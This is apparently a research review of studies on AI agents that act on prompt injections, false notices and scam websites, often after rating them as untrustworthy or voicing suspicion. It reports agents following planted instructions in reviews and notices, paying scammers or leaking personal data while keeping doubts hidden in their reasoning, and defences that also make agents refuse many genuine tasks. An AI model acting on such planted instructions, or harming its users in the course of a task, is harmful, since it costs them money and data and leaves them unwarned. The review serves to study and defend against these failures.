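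This benchmark, StakeBench, consists mostly of prompt injection rather than false evidence. Wang and colleagues planted instructions in reviews, ratings and product details in a simulated shop, and ran two agent programs, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack success rate ranged from 42% to 69% across the four combinations of program and model. Attacks aimed at the user succeeded about half the time but disrupted the user's own task in fewer than one run in five, so many users would have received what they asked for without learning that anything else had happened.

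The evidence around a planted instruction can affect whether an agent follows it. Wang and colleagues changed only the star rating beside a review that called for a cancellation. GPT-5 carried out the cancellation in 56% of runs when the rating matched the review's complaints and in 19% when it contradicted them. Gemini 2.5 Flash cancelled in 86% of runs either way. GPT-5's behavior apparently depended partly on whether the review was believable, although it should not have followed instructions from a review at all. An attacker who writes both the review and the rating can make them agree.

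Wang and colleagues also tried false evidence without an instruction. They added invented promotional claims to the picture of a 15-can pack of a soft drink and left the text of the page alone. Agents then chose that pack 77% of the time, up from 10%. When the page also showed ratings, with a low one for the 15-can pack, they chose it 23% of the time. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the low rating weakening the picture's effect without removing it. But they didn't test the page with ratings and the original picture, so they can't tell how much of the 23% came from the altered picture and how much from the agents' ordinary preferences.

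## Asking for a credibility rating, then watching the action

In the studies of charts and shops, researchers had to infer what an agent believed from what it did. Kanaan and colleagues first asked for a credibility rating, which they could compare with the action that followed. When they ran the test without asking for a rating, the models acted differently, so asking affects the behavior being studied.

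### The notices and the tools

The test uses 196 false notices from invented organisations. Of these, 79 ask for a payment or for credentials such as a one-time code, much like familiar scams. The other 117 concern logistics, such as a change to a schedule, location or procedure. The team had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini write the notices for this test because its earlier generated texts contained no instructions for readers. An audit also found those earlier texts to be mostly true or unverifiable. For each false notice, GPT-4o also wrote an accompanying user's request and a genuine notice from the same organisation with a harmless request.

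The model gives a credibility rating from 1 to 7 and receives the user's request in the same conversation. It can then submit a web form, send a payment, message some contacts or add a calendar event, all simulated. Harmful execution means a completed tool call containing the details that would cause the loss. Legitimate execution means the correct call in response to the matching genuine notice. A program scored the calls. Two people checked 60 of them, and their agreed verdict matched the program's in 56.

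Each model saw each notice once per condition, so chance alone could move an overall rate by up to about seven percentage points either way, and the rates for smaller groups of notices by more.

### Acting on notices the model distrusts

| Model | Harmful execution, all false notices | Notices rated 3 or lower | Payment and credential notices rated 3 or lower | Logistics notices rated 3 or lower | Legitimate execution |
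|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 75% | 63% | 39% | 92% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 83% | 73% | 65% | 94% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT | 72% | 67% | 34% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 27% | 0% | 46% | 89% |

Models acted on between 27% and 99% of the notices they had rated 3 or lower. The ratings did partly predict action. For every model except Qwen3-14B, each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of acting by 2.3 to 16.9. At the smallest of these effects, a model that acted half the time at a rating of 3 would act 70% of the time at a rating of 4.

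Among logistics notices alone, though, the four open-weight models' ratings had no significant relationship with whether they acted on the notices. These models acted on 93% to 99% of logistics notices, so there were few refusals for the ratings to predict. If models rated payment requests lower than logistics notices and also refused them more often, that difference may explain part of the overall relationship between ratings and actions.

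Gemini-3.6-Flash refused every payment and credential notice but acted on 48% of the logistics notices, whose credibility it rated 1.70 on average. Kanaan and colleagues suggest that a recognisable risk in the action influenced the models more than credibility did. That could be sensible, since a wrong date in a calendar is easy to delete and nobody can take back a one-time code. But the two groups also differ in topic, and some logistics errors are serious, since a voter who goes to the wrong place may not get to vote.

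### Archived attacks

Kanaan and colleagues repeated the test with 204 real attacks, made up of 104 false claims from fact-checking archives and 100 smishing messages (phishing attempts sent by text). They replaced the links, phone numbers and email addresses with harmless placeholders, and wrote requests and genuine counterparts as before.

The four open-weight models acted on 72% to 98% of the smishing messages. Averaged over all five models, the action rate did not differ significantly from the rate for the invented notices, although the models rated the smishing messages about one point lower for credibility. This is more evidence that models are not much less likely to act on messages they rate as less credible.

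Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on 5% of the smishing messages, 29% of the invented notices and 45% of the fact-checked claims, a large difference that its average doesn't show. The fact-checked claims are a weaker test, because two of the researchers reviewed 50 of them and found that only 30 gave the reader a concrete instruction. On those 30, the five models' average rate was 79%, so the vaguer claims don't seem to have inflated the result.

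### Asking the question changes the action

When Kanaan and colleagues dropped the rating question and went straight to the user's request, harmful execution rose by 15 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 18.

| Model | Rating first | No rating question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 75% | 98% | 23 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 83% | 91% | 8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 0 |
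| Gemma-2-27B-IT | 72% | 97% | 25 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 48% | 19 |

This is an elicitation effect, meaning that asking a model what it believes changes what it does. A test that always asks first will make agents look safer than they are in ordinary use, where users rarely ask for a credibility score before asking the agent to make a payment.

Without the question, the rate of harmful action was 27 points higher for payment and credential notices and 7 points higher for logistics notices. Kanaan and colleagues describe the effect as concentrated in payment and credential notices. But the models already acted on about 87% of logistics notices with the question in place, so the rate for those could rise by no more than 13 points. It makes more sense to compare the share of notices on which the models took no harmful action. The question roughly doubled that share in both groups, from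 about 24% to 51% for payment and credential notices and from about 6% to 13% for logistics notices.

Asking for a rating also seems to have interfered little with genuine requests. In a later experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT carried out 97.5% of them both with and without the rating question. The question reduced harmful execution from 92% to 78% for Llama and from 94% to 87% for Gemma.

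Research on what people share online has found much the same pattern. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) pooled 20 randomised experiments with 26,863 participants. Prompts that made people think about accuracy reduced their intention to share false headlines by 10% and had no significant effect on their intention to share true ones.

*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* explains how such prompts can separate two reasons for sharing a falsehood. Some people don't stop to consider whether a headline is true, and a prompt should make them more careful. Others know it is false and share it anyway, for example to cause trouble, and they learn nothing new from a prompt. By the same reasoning, the models' 15-point difference consists of actions they took because nothing had made them consider credibility. That is about a sixth of the harmful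 actions they took when nobody asked for a rating, and the other five-sixths happened even when they were asked.

Attention also seems to matter after a model has given its rating. In a further condition, Kanaan and colleagues reminded the models of their own ratings, which were already in the conversation, and harmful execution fell by another 16 points. It fell from 83% to 56% for Gemma-2-9B-IT but stayed at 99% for Qwen3-14B.

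The question may instead work as a hint. A user who asks how credible a notice is probably has doubts about it, and a user who repeats the answer seems to think it matters. The agent would then be acting more cautiously because it has new evidence about what the user wants. Pennycook and Rand's most common prompt largely avoids this problem, because people rated one neutral headline before they saw the ones they might share. In an equivalent test for agents, the agent would first rate an unrelated notice. If harmful execution still fell, a hint about the notice at hand couldn't be the reason.

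The wording of the question may matter too. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when agents should ask before acting, asked ten models the same 48 questions in five equivalent formats. How often a model chose to act varied between formats by as little as 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and as much as 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. Given differences that large, the 15-point effect is best read as specific to the one question asked and the five models tested.

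### Ways to get a rating without disturbing the action

A tester can put the question to a copy of the agent rather than the agent itself, as Smolin and Wilder did. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) used the same method at every decision point in recorded runs of agents that could keep using a tool or stop and answer. The researchers asked one copy about the usefulness of the evidence and another whether to continue, so that neither answer could affect the other.

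Asking a copy of the agent keeps the question from affecting the action, but the question can still change the belief being measured. Having to judge credibility may make the copy suspicious, while the agent that acts never considers the matter. The elicitation effect gives reason to expect this, because the question would change nothing if models always formed a judgement without being asked. Okcu and colleagues excluded their models' answers from their main measure of the belief-action gap because the answers came from separate runs of the model.

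The design can also change the size of the gap between ratings and actions. Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on 27% of the notices it had just rated 3 or lower. It gave low ratings to most false notices, and it acted on 48% of them when it wasn't asked for a rating. If a tester had taken the ratings from copies and the actions from undisturbed runs, the gap would probably have been closer to 48%.

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much agents' judgements and actions can differ when they are measured in separate runs. The study rebuilt 363 reported scam sites and tested agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When the user asked for an ordinary task such as a purchase, the agents completed the payment or other final step in 11% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. When a user asked them in separate runs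 whether each site was legitimate or a scam, they identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of the ones that had deceived them. They wrongly called at most 9% of the legitimate sites scams, so they weren't simply calling everything a scam. But asking whether a site is a scam raises that possibility, so Wu and colleagues say their results don't establish whether the agents had recognised the same risks when they paid.

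Asking for the rating after the action also leaves the action unaffected, but the action may influence the rating. *Ask WhAI* (2025) had models play doctors and found that a model that first gave a diagnosis and then stated its belief in it seemed to try to keep the two consistent. An agent that has just paid an invoice may likewise rate it as more credible than it would have before paying, which would shrink the belief-action gap even though the agent behaved no better.

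Randomly assigning who gets asked a question measures how much the question changes behaviour, though it doesn't prevent the change. Researchers have long used this method to test whether questionnaires affect what people do. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 trials that randomly assigned over 100,000 people to answer questions or not. The questions had an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations on behaviours such as vaccination and exercise, and no detectable effect in the six trials that had registered their plans in advance. The language models' harmful execution changed by roughly 0.5 standard deviations, but the comparison is loose because the models acted immediately after the question, while people often had weeks or months in between.

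Researchers studying people need random assignment because a person can meet a situation for the first time only once. A model can meet it afresh in every run, so Kanaan and colleagues could test every notice with and without the rating question. Their comparison shows how much the question changes the action, but not what a model thinks of the notice when it isn't asked. The most informative design would compare three versions of the same run: one in which the agent rates the notice and then acts, one in which it only acts, and one in which a copy gives the rating and the original acts. If the copies' ratings matched those of the agents that rated first, the tester could at least use them to predict the actions of the agents that weren't asked.

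### Whether the agent is simply obeying its user

An agent that thinks it should do what its user asks can call a notice fake and still act on it without contradicting itself. A bank clerk may suspect that a customer is sending money to a fraudster, say so, and still make the transfer because the account is the customer's. This is another case of the identification problem, in which the hidden goal is obedience.

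To test this, Kanaan and colleagues removed the direct request. The user now said that the notice had arrived, listed the details a tool call would need, and left the agent to decide what to do. The team compared 391 false notices and real attacks with and without the request. Without it, harmful execution fell to 54% of its earlier level (95% confidence interval 51% to 57%). Among notices that the models rated 3 or lower, it fell from 67% to 27%.

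Before running the experiment, the team decided that if at least half of the harmful execution remained, it would conclude that obedience could not fully explain the behaviour. The average across five very different models only just met that threshold.

| Model | Harmful execution, user asks for the action | User only forwards the notice | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77% | 60% | 78% |
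| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 65% | 66% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 87% | 39% | 45% |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT | 77% | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 28% | 1% | 4% |

Three of the five models fall below the halfway mark. For Gemini-3.6-Flash, the only recent model, almost nothing remains. Obedience explains its behavior well, but not that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, which acted on most of the notices without being told to.

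Even these figures may understate the role of obedience, because a user who forwards a notice with an account number and a one-time code seems to expect the agent to use them. But legitimate execution fell by a similar proportion, so some of the drop probably occurred because the user's wishes were no longer clear, rather than because agents had more freedom to use their own judgement. Adding a sentence that allowed the agent to decline reduced harmful execution by 33 points, but legitimate execution fell again.

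Agents on scam websites often explained their actions by what the user had authorised. Of the 354 that voiced a concern but still went ahead, 317 cited the user's request as their reason. In 1,230 of the 1,700 runs where agents stopped and warned the user, they said the request did not authorise the site's terms. Wu and colleagues treat these as the agents' stated explanations, not as established causes, but the explanations show that models can interpret the same kind of request as either permission or a limit.

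Scoring whether an agent warns its user when it acts would help to separate obedience from inconsistency. An agent that distrusts a notice but defers to its user has good reason to say so as it acts, like the bank clerk. An agent whose rating has no influence on its conduct may pay without comment. The money leaves the account in both cases, but a user who reads a warning can still phone the bank. Kanaan and colleagues counted both cases as harmful execution and did not record which calls came with a warning.

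### Making a notice look more like a scam

In the team's other intervention, GPT-4o made 395 false notices and attacks less credible by adding signs of phishing, such as spelling mistakes and a generic greeting, without changing the claim or the requested action. Average credibility ratings fell by 0.96 points, but harmful execution fell by only 4.8 percentage points. The models acted on 64.6% of the rewritten notices that they had rated 1 or 2.

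Kanaan and colleagues conclude that the request affects harmful execution far more than apparent credibility does. But the comparison is uneven, because the models already rated most of the original notices as untrustworthy. The average rating fell from about 2.4 to 1.5, and a drop from such a low starting point may not cross the cut-off at which a model stops acting. A change from 6 to 2 would test the influence of credibility much better.

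The average also includes Qwen3-14B, which acted on 98% of the notices with or without the signs of phishing. In Gemini-3.6-Flash, the average rating fell from 1.41 to 1.02 and harmful execution fell by a quarter, from 28% to 21%. Both Gemma models also acted significantly less often. For these three models, the rating is weakly connected to behavior.

### Falsehoods that an agent cannot check

Many of the logistics notices may not be a fair test. If a notice falsely says that an office has moved to another street, and the agent has no map, website or phone number to check this with, acting on the notice would be a reasonable mistake. Kanaan and colleagues accept that models couldn't verify some of these claims, so they interpret the logistics figures alongside the ratings and the results on genuine notices.

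The objection has real force against the overall harmful execution rates but less against the gap, which counts only notices the model itself had rated 3 or lower. A rating of 2 out of 7 shows that the model had some suspicion, but not that it judged the notice false. The scale doesn't define what probability a 2 stands for, and when an action takes little effort and can be undone, even a small chance that the notice is true may be enough to justify it.

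Without the logistics notices, the gap on payment and credential notices is still 34% to 99% for the four open-weight models, so undetectable falsehoods don't explain it. For Gemini-3.6-Flash, the gap disappears. Its remaining gap on the invented notices therefore comes entirely from the logistics notices, where the falsehood was hard to detect, the action was often low-stakes, and the user had requested it. That is much weaker evidence of a conflict between belief and action than a 27% gap would normally be.

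### Warnings and worked examples

Kanaan and colleagues tried several ways to make the models act more safely. The simplest was a 44-word forewarning that fraudsters often use urgent deadlines, account checks and fees, with an instruction to verify such claims through an independent official channel before acting. They also tried prebunking, a method from research on people that combines a warning with a weakened example of a false message and an explanation of what is wrong with it. As a control, they used an unrelated text about as long as the prebunks, and it had almost no effect.

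| Model | Harmful, no defence | Harmful, forewarning | Harmful, better of two prebunks | Legitimate, no defence | Legitimate, forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 75% | 53% | 62% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 83% | 79% | 81% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT | 72% | 52% | 56% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 7% | 11% | 89% | 48% |

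The forewarning significantly reduced harmful execution in every model except Qwen3-14B. Neither prebunk beat it in any model, even when the examples had the same form as the attacks. In an earlier test with 20 hand-written claims, a different prebunk beat the forewarning for Gemma-2-27B-IT (23% harmful execution versus 44%), but it made no difference for Gemma-2-9B-IT and did worse for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. So a good example may help some models, but a warning is shorter and more reliable.

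All three messages made every model better at rating genuine notices higher than false ones. But Qwen3-14B kept acting on at least 97% of the false notices.

The forewarning also reduced legitimate execution. For Gemma-2-27B-IT, legitimate execution fell 7 points while harmful execution fell 20, which looks like a reasonable tradeoff. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, legitimate execution fell 18 points and harmful execution fell 22, so the model seems mostly to have become less likely to use its tools at all. For Gemini-3.6-Flash, legitimate execution fell 41 points and harmful execution fell 22. All these trials began with the rating question, so they measure the effect of adding a warning when the model has already considered credibility.

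### Training on false notices

The team also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine notices paired with the correct action. Control models got the same amount of training on genuine notices alone. The team trained each version three times and tested it on the 204 real attacks and 203 genuine requests.

| Model and test | Harmful: untrained | Harmful: control | Harmful: trained to refuse | Legitimate: untrained | Legitimate: trained to refuse |
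|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 97.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 97.5% | 99.0% |

When the rating question came first, training protected the models far more than any message did. Much of that protection disappeared without the question, even though the training examples had never included it. The elicitation effect grew from 15 points before training to 44 after it for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 7 to 28 for Gemma-2-9B-IT. After training, Gemma-2-9B-IT's legitimate execution was also 15 points lower with the question than without it, a drop that wasn't there before. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without the question, results varied so much across the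 three training runs that the researchers can't rule out that refusal training was no better than the control.

Training the control version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on genuine requests raised its rate of harmful execution from 77.5% to 97.2%. A company that trains an agent only on examples of tasks done well may therefore make the agent easier to deceive.

The figures for legitimate execution probably overstate how well the training works. In the one training pair that Kanaan and colleagues print in full, the false notice announces a sudden closure with a same-day deadline, while the genuine notice invites students to a volunteer fair. A model could do well on such pairs by refusing whatever sounds urgent. It would then also refuse genuine urgent notices, but a test whose genuine notices are mostly not urgent wouldn't reveal this.

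Combining the trained models with a prebunk cut harmful execution to 12.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 7.4% for Gemma-2-9B-IT, but legitimate execution dropped to 76.0% and 71.6%. Kanaan and colleagues advise against the combination.

### When a warning is worth its cost

Whether a defence is worthwhile depends on how many of the notices an agent receives are false. Let *q* be that share, *H* the cost of one harmful action, and *G* the cost of failing to do one genuine task. If the defence lowers harmful execution by *h* and legitimate execution by *g*, it pays when

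*qhH* > (1 − *q*)*gG*, or equivalently *H*/*G* > ((1 − *q*)/*q*) × (*g*/*h*).

Suppose Gemini-3.6-Flash handles 10,000 notices and 1 in 100 is false. Of the 100 false notices, it acts on 29 without the forewarning and 7 with it, so the forewarning prevents 22 harmful actions. Of the 9,900 genuine notices, it handles 8,811 correctly without the forewarning and 4,752 with it, so the forewarning loses 4,059 genuine tasks, or about 185 per harmful action prevented. The forewarning is worthwhile only if one harmful action is worse than losing that many tasks. If half the notices are false, it prevents 1,100 harmful actions and loses 2,050 tasks, or about 1.9 per harmful action prevented.

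A test with equal numbers of false and genuine notices is therefore a poor guide to an inbox where nearly everything is genuine. The next table applies the same calculation to other defences. The training rows compare the trained and untrained models on the real attacks, with the rating question asked first.

| Defence | Model | Break-even cost, 1 in 100 false | Break-even cost, half false |
|---|---|---|---|
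| Forewarning | Gemini-3.6-Flash | 185 lost tasks | 1.9 |
| Forewarning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81 | 0.8 |
| Forewarning | Gemma-2-27B-IT | 35 | 0.35 |
| Training to refuse | Gemma-2-9B-IT | 19 | 0.2 |
| Training to refuse | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.8 | 0.02 |

If a lost task costs the user £2 worth of time, forewarning Gemini-3.6-Flash is worthwhile when a harmful action costs more than about £370. All 22 actions the warning prevented after the rating question concerned logistics. Some of those could be serious, such as a missed deadline for financial aid, but many would cost far less than £370. A stolen bank login could easily cost more, but after the rating question the model refused every payment and credential notice even without the warning. The warning might be more worthwhile without the rating question, because the unwarned model then acted on more false notices.

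A lost task may also cost less than £2. Legitimate execution counts only completed calls, so an agent that asks "Shall I go ahead?" gets the same score as one that refuses outright, even though the user can simply answer "yes".

A warning can work without losing this many legitimate tasks. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, saying that some websites may be scams and that the agent should check before paying or sharing details. Across Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, it cut the share of scam sites that deceived the agent by 24 percentage points and the completion of tasks on legitimate sites by 3. If 1 site in 100 is a scam, the warning breaks even when one deception does as much harm as about 12 lost tasks. That figure is rough because the study had only 53 legitimate sites, so the 3-point drop amounts to about five tasks across the three models.

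These models are newer than Gemini-3.6-Flash, which may explain part of the difference. The websites also made the warning easier to follow. Wu and colleagues placed a visible sign of the fraud on every scam site before the final step, so an agent that checked the page could find it. In their forewarning, Kanaan and colleagues told the models to verify claims through an independent official channel, but the models' four tools could only submit forms, pay, send messages and add calendar events. A model that took the warning literally had no way to verify a genuine notice, so it could not act on it.

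## Agents that notice a danger and act anyway

Wu and colleagues' scam sites deceived the agent in 492 runs. In 220 of these (45%), the agent mentioned a specific risk on the site and then paid or handed over data. One agent questioned a rental deposit that had to go to a private individual. It sent the money anyway, even though the site stated that the deposit would not count towards the rent.

### Suspicion written into the trace

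After a sign of the fraud appeared on screen, the deceived agents took a median of only two actions before the final one. They visited the site's terms, reviews, contact or About page in only 13 of the 492 runs. Users would have seen few of the agents' doubts, because in 164 of the 220 runs the concern appeared in the agent's reasoning but in none of its visible replies.

In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) gave agents a user's personal details and sent them to 91 invented scam sites. The models were GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. A session counted as a leak if a critical item, such as a social security number, card number or password, reached the attacker's server. A separate language model judged whether the agent had called the site suspicious in its reasoning.

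Agents leaked in 72.7% of sessions without any privacy guidance and in 49.4% when prompted to stop before submitting anything and ask themselves whether the site was safe. With that prompt, they leaked in 35.9% of the sessions in which they had voiced suspicion and in 66.1% of the others. An agent that always stopped after noticing a scam would have leaked in none of the sessions in which it voiced suspicion, so the 35.9% is how far the agents fell short. The project's web page instead gives the shortfall as 30.2 points, which is the difference between the two rates and measures how much less often agents leaked when they had voiced suspicion.

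If these rates cover the same sessions, agents voiced suspicion in about 55% of them, and both voiced suspicion and leaked in about 20%. They therefore voiced suspicion in about 40% of the sessions where they leaked, close to Wu and colleagues' 45%. Some of them may have voiced it only after leaking. Llama 4 Scout made the remark in the paper's title after it had submitted a social security number and card details.

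The two studies differ in how readily their agents gave up such data. Wu and colleagues' agents went ahead in only 2% of scams that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Wu and colleagues used newer models, and their sites always showed a sign of the fraud. Either could explain the difference.

### Recognition in a separate test

Researchers can also test whether a model recognises a danger when it has no task to finish. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 328 recorded runs in which an agent had done something risky with simulated tools, such as deleting files without checking whether the user needed them. The researchers described each case to the model in general terms and asked whether the action was risky, then asked the same about the full record. Finally, they cut the record off before the risky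 step and had the agent continue. A language model scored the agent's next actions for safety from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as a pass.

Models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 passed the general questions more than 98% of the time. They recognised the risk in the full record in 78.2% of cases on average, but acted safely in only 13.3%. So they must have recognised the risk and still acted unsafely in at least 78.2 − 13.3 = 64.9% of cases, even if they recognised it every time they acted safely.

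This probably overstates the gap. Every record contained a risky action, so a model that labelled everything risky would have got full marks on both sets of questions. The cases also came from runs in which agents had already gone wrong, one small risk was enough to fail the final test, and all the models are now old.

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) shows how much a gap between judging and acting can depend on the test's design. On 100 tasks such as issuing a refund, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 judged a proposed action correctly 95% to 99% of the time when they were given all the evidence. When they had to find the evidence and carry out the action themselves, they succeeded in 28% to 52% of the same tasks. But when the researchers supplied the proposed action in both conditions and balanced the right answers, judging was only 5 to 22 percentage points more accurate than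 acting in seven of the eight configurations with enough data, and acting was more accurate in the eighth. Most of the original gap therefore probably reflects the extra work that acting required.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pairs every dangerous task with a harmless twin, so a model that always answered "stop" would do badly. In one task, an email asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. The session's page lists a hot tub at 40 °C, and another page records that the client is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. In the twin, the tub is at 32 °C. Nothing on the pages is false or misleading, but no single page gives both the tub's temperature and the client's limit. The booking site's log shows whether the agent confirmed the dangerous session.

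The researchers also showed models the relevant pages and asked whether to proceed or stop. With reasoning switched on, the models answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the dangerous tasks and 9% to 15% of the twins, so they could clearly tell the two apart. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's answers predicted its conduct, but not very well. In separate runs as an agent, it made the dangerous booking in 200 of the 419 tasks (48%) for which it had answered "stop" and in 27 of the 29 for which it had answered "proceed".

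| Study | Evidence of recognition | Evidence of the action | Runs with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | The agent mentions a specific risk on the site | The site's log | 10% |
| Roy and colleagues, strongest prompt | A judge finds suspicion in the agent's reasoning | Data reach the attacker's server | about 20% |
| Tang and colleagues | The model calls the recorded run risky | A judge scores the next actions | at least 65% |
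| Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | The model answers "stop" when shown the pages | The booking site's log | 45% |
| Zhou and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash | The same | The same | 36% |
| Zhou and colleagues, later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash build | The same | The same | 16% |

The leading commercial models in Zhou and colleagues' study rarely made the dangerous booking. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it named the risk in 90% of dangerous runs. GPT-6.1-sol, on its low reasoning setting, made the booking in 3.6% of them. The open-weight and lower-cost models that the researchers tested as general-purpose agents made it in 17.5% to 91.6%. But the more cautious models also completed fewer of the harmless twins. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 78% and GPT-6.1-sol 84%, while the other group completed at least 92%.

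### Where the warning appears

Zhou and colleagues also stated the danger in a single sentence and varied where that sentence appeared, keeping the rest of the task identical. The next table gives the share of runs that ended in the dangerous booking for two builds of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with and without reasoning.

| Where the sentence appears | First build, no reasoning | First build, reasoning | Later build, no reasoning | Later build, reasoning |
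|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78.0% | 51.9% | 70.9% | 15.2% |
| In the email, on screen | 58.3% | 16.4% | 54.7% | 7.4% |
| In the user's instruction, quoting the email's sender | 14.4% | 1.9% | 26.1% | 0.2% |
| In the user's instruction, in the user's own voice | 7.6% | 2.2% | 17.0% | 0.9% |

The same warning stopped the agent far more often when it appeared in the instruction than when it appeared on screen. Most of the difference comes from where the warning appears, and little from who gives it. Moving the sender's words from the email into the instruction cut dangerous bookings by 7 to 44 percentage points, whereas putting them in the user's own voice changed the rate by less than 10 points. However, a user who passes on a warning seems to care about it, so the agent may also infer something about the user's wishes from the quotation.

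The agent saw the email only in a screenshot but received the instruction as text. A pilot with 30 rules and shorter tasks separated the effect of the warning's format from that of its source. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took the harmful action in 25% of runs when the warning was in the screenshot, 7% when it arrived as text described as coming from the page, and 10% when it arrived as text from the user. The figures for GLM-5.3-Flash were 45%, 4% and 4%. If these models had simply learned to discount web page content, they should have taken the harmful action more often when the text was labelled as the page's than when it came from the user. Only DeepSeek without reasoning did so, at 39% against 11%. An agent that receives web pages as text might therefore heed on-screen warnings much more often.

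A warning in the instruction also seems to work best when it names the danger. When Zhou and colleagues gave the first DeepSeek build only a general instruction to check for anything unsafe, its dangerous bookings with reasoning fell from 50% to 28%, compared with 2% when the user named the hazard. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites*, a 2026 conference paper that tested twelve recent models, found that simple attacker-owned sites could get agents to leak sensitive data even when the agents' instructions explicitly forbade sharing it. To obey a general ban, an agent still has to recognize that filling in a particular form would violate it.

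### Obedience and haste

In every version of Zhou and colleagues' study, the user asked for the same booking, and the agents complied least when the user stated the danger along with the request. Simple obedience to the user therefore doesn't explain these results well, though it partly explained why agents acted harmfully on false notices.

The agents' silence is also evidence against obedience as an explanation, because we would expect a deferential agent, like the bank clerk, to voice its doubts. With reasoning on, the first DeepSeek build made the dangerous booking without telling the user anything in 50.3% of runs, and made it and told the user in 1.6%. Obedience may explain more of the harmful bookings in runs where the email stated the danger. The agents mentioned the problem in between a quarter and a half of those bookings, depending on how strictly the researchers counted.

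Obedience also can't explain why Wu and colleagues' agents treated payments and credentials so differently, since the user had asked for the task in both cases. After voicing a concern, the agents went ahead in 328 of 1,433 payment runs (23%) but only 3 of 360 runs (0.8%) involving credentials, card details or wallet access. As with the false notices, they seem to respond more to a recognisable type of risk than to a doubt about the particular case.

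Lin and colleagues tested deference more directly. In 43 tasks, they withheld a record the agent needed to establish that the action was justified. DeepSeek-V4-Flash acted anyway in 23 tasks, GLM-5.2 in 20 and Qwen3.8-Flash in 23. In 65 of these 66 runs, the agent had used the tool that should have returned the record, though this doesn't prove that it noticed the record was missing before it acted. When the person making the request said that the record had already been checked and was satisfactory, the numbers fell to 6, 10 and 6. A deferential agent would have acted more often. The claim probably drew the agent's attention to a record it couldn't find, much as asking for a credibility rating draws attention to credibility.

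Urgency made no clear difference in two studies. Lin and colleagues added it to the request, while Roy and colleagues compared matched scam sites with and without urgent wording. Neither experiment varied the agent's own tendency to finish its task, which is different from the pressure of a countdown on a page.

When agents acted in Lin and colleagues' single-action tasks, they did so before finishing the required checks in 37% to 67% of runs, depending on the configuration. In tasks where the right outcome was to investigate and then do nothing, they gave up before finishing the investigation in 22% to 63% of runs. They cut their checks short whether or not they acted, which looks more like haste than eagerness to act. Once they had the evidence, nine of the ten configurations carried out a single action correctly at least 93% of the time.

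### A danger noticed and then lost

Zhou and colleagues had two language models read what agents wrote before booking. In 81% to 87% of harmful runs by the later DeepSeek build, the agent had stated the conflict outright. One agent wrote that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, then confirmed the scan.

This percentage understates how useful the reasoning was because it leaves out the runs that ended well. The same agent stopped and asked in 52.3% of runs and made the harmful booking in 15.2%, and it had also stated the conflict in nearly all the runs where it stopped. At most about a fifth of the runs where it stated the conflict ended in harm, compared with about half for the first build. Switching reasoning on also reduced harmful bookings for all four models tested with and without it, for example from 91.6% to 47.3% for Qwen3.8-Max. Written reasoning therefore seems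 to influence the action, but not reliably.

Some of the failures may have happened because the agent program deleted the agent's reasoning after each step, though it kept the agent's past actions and the last two screenshots. An agent could work out halfway through a task that the hot tub was dangerous and have no record of that conclusion when it reached the final button.

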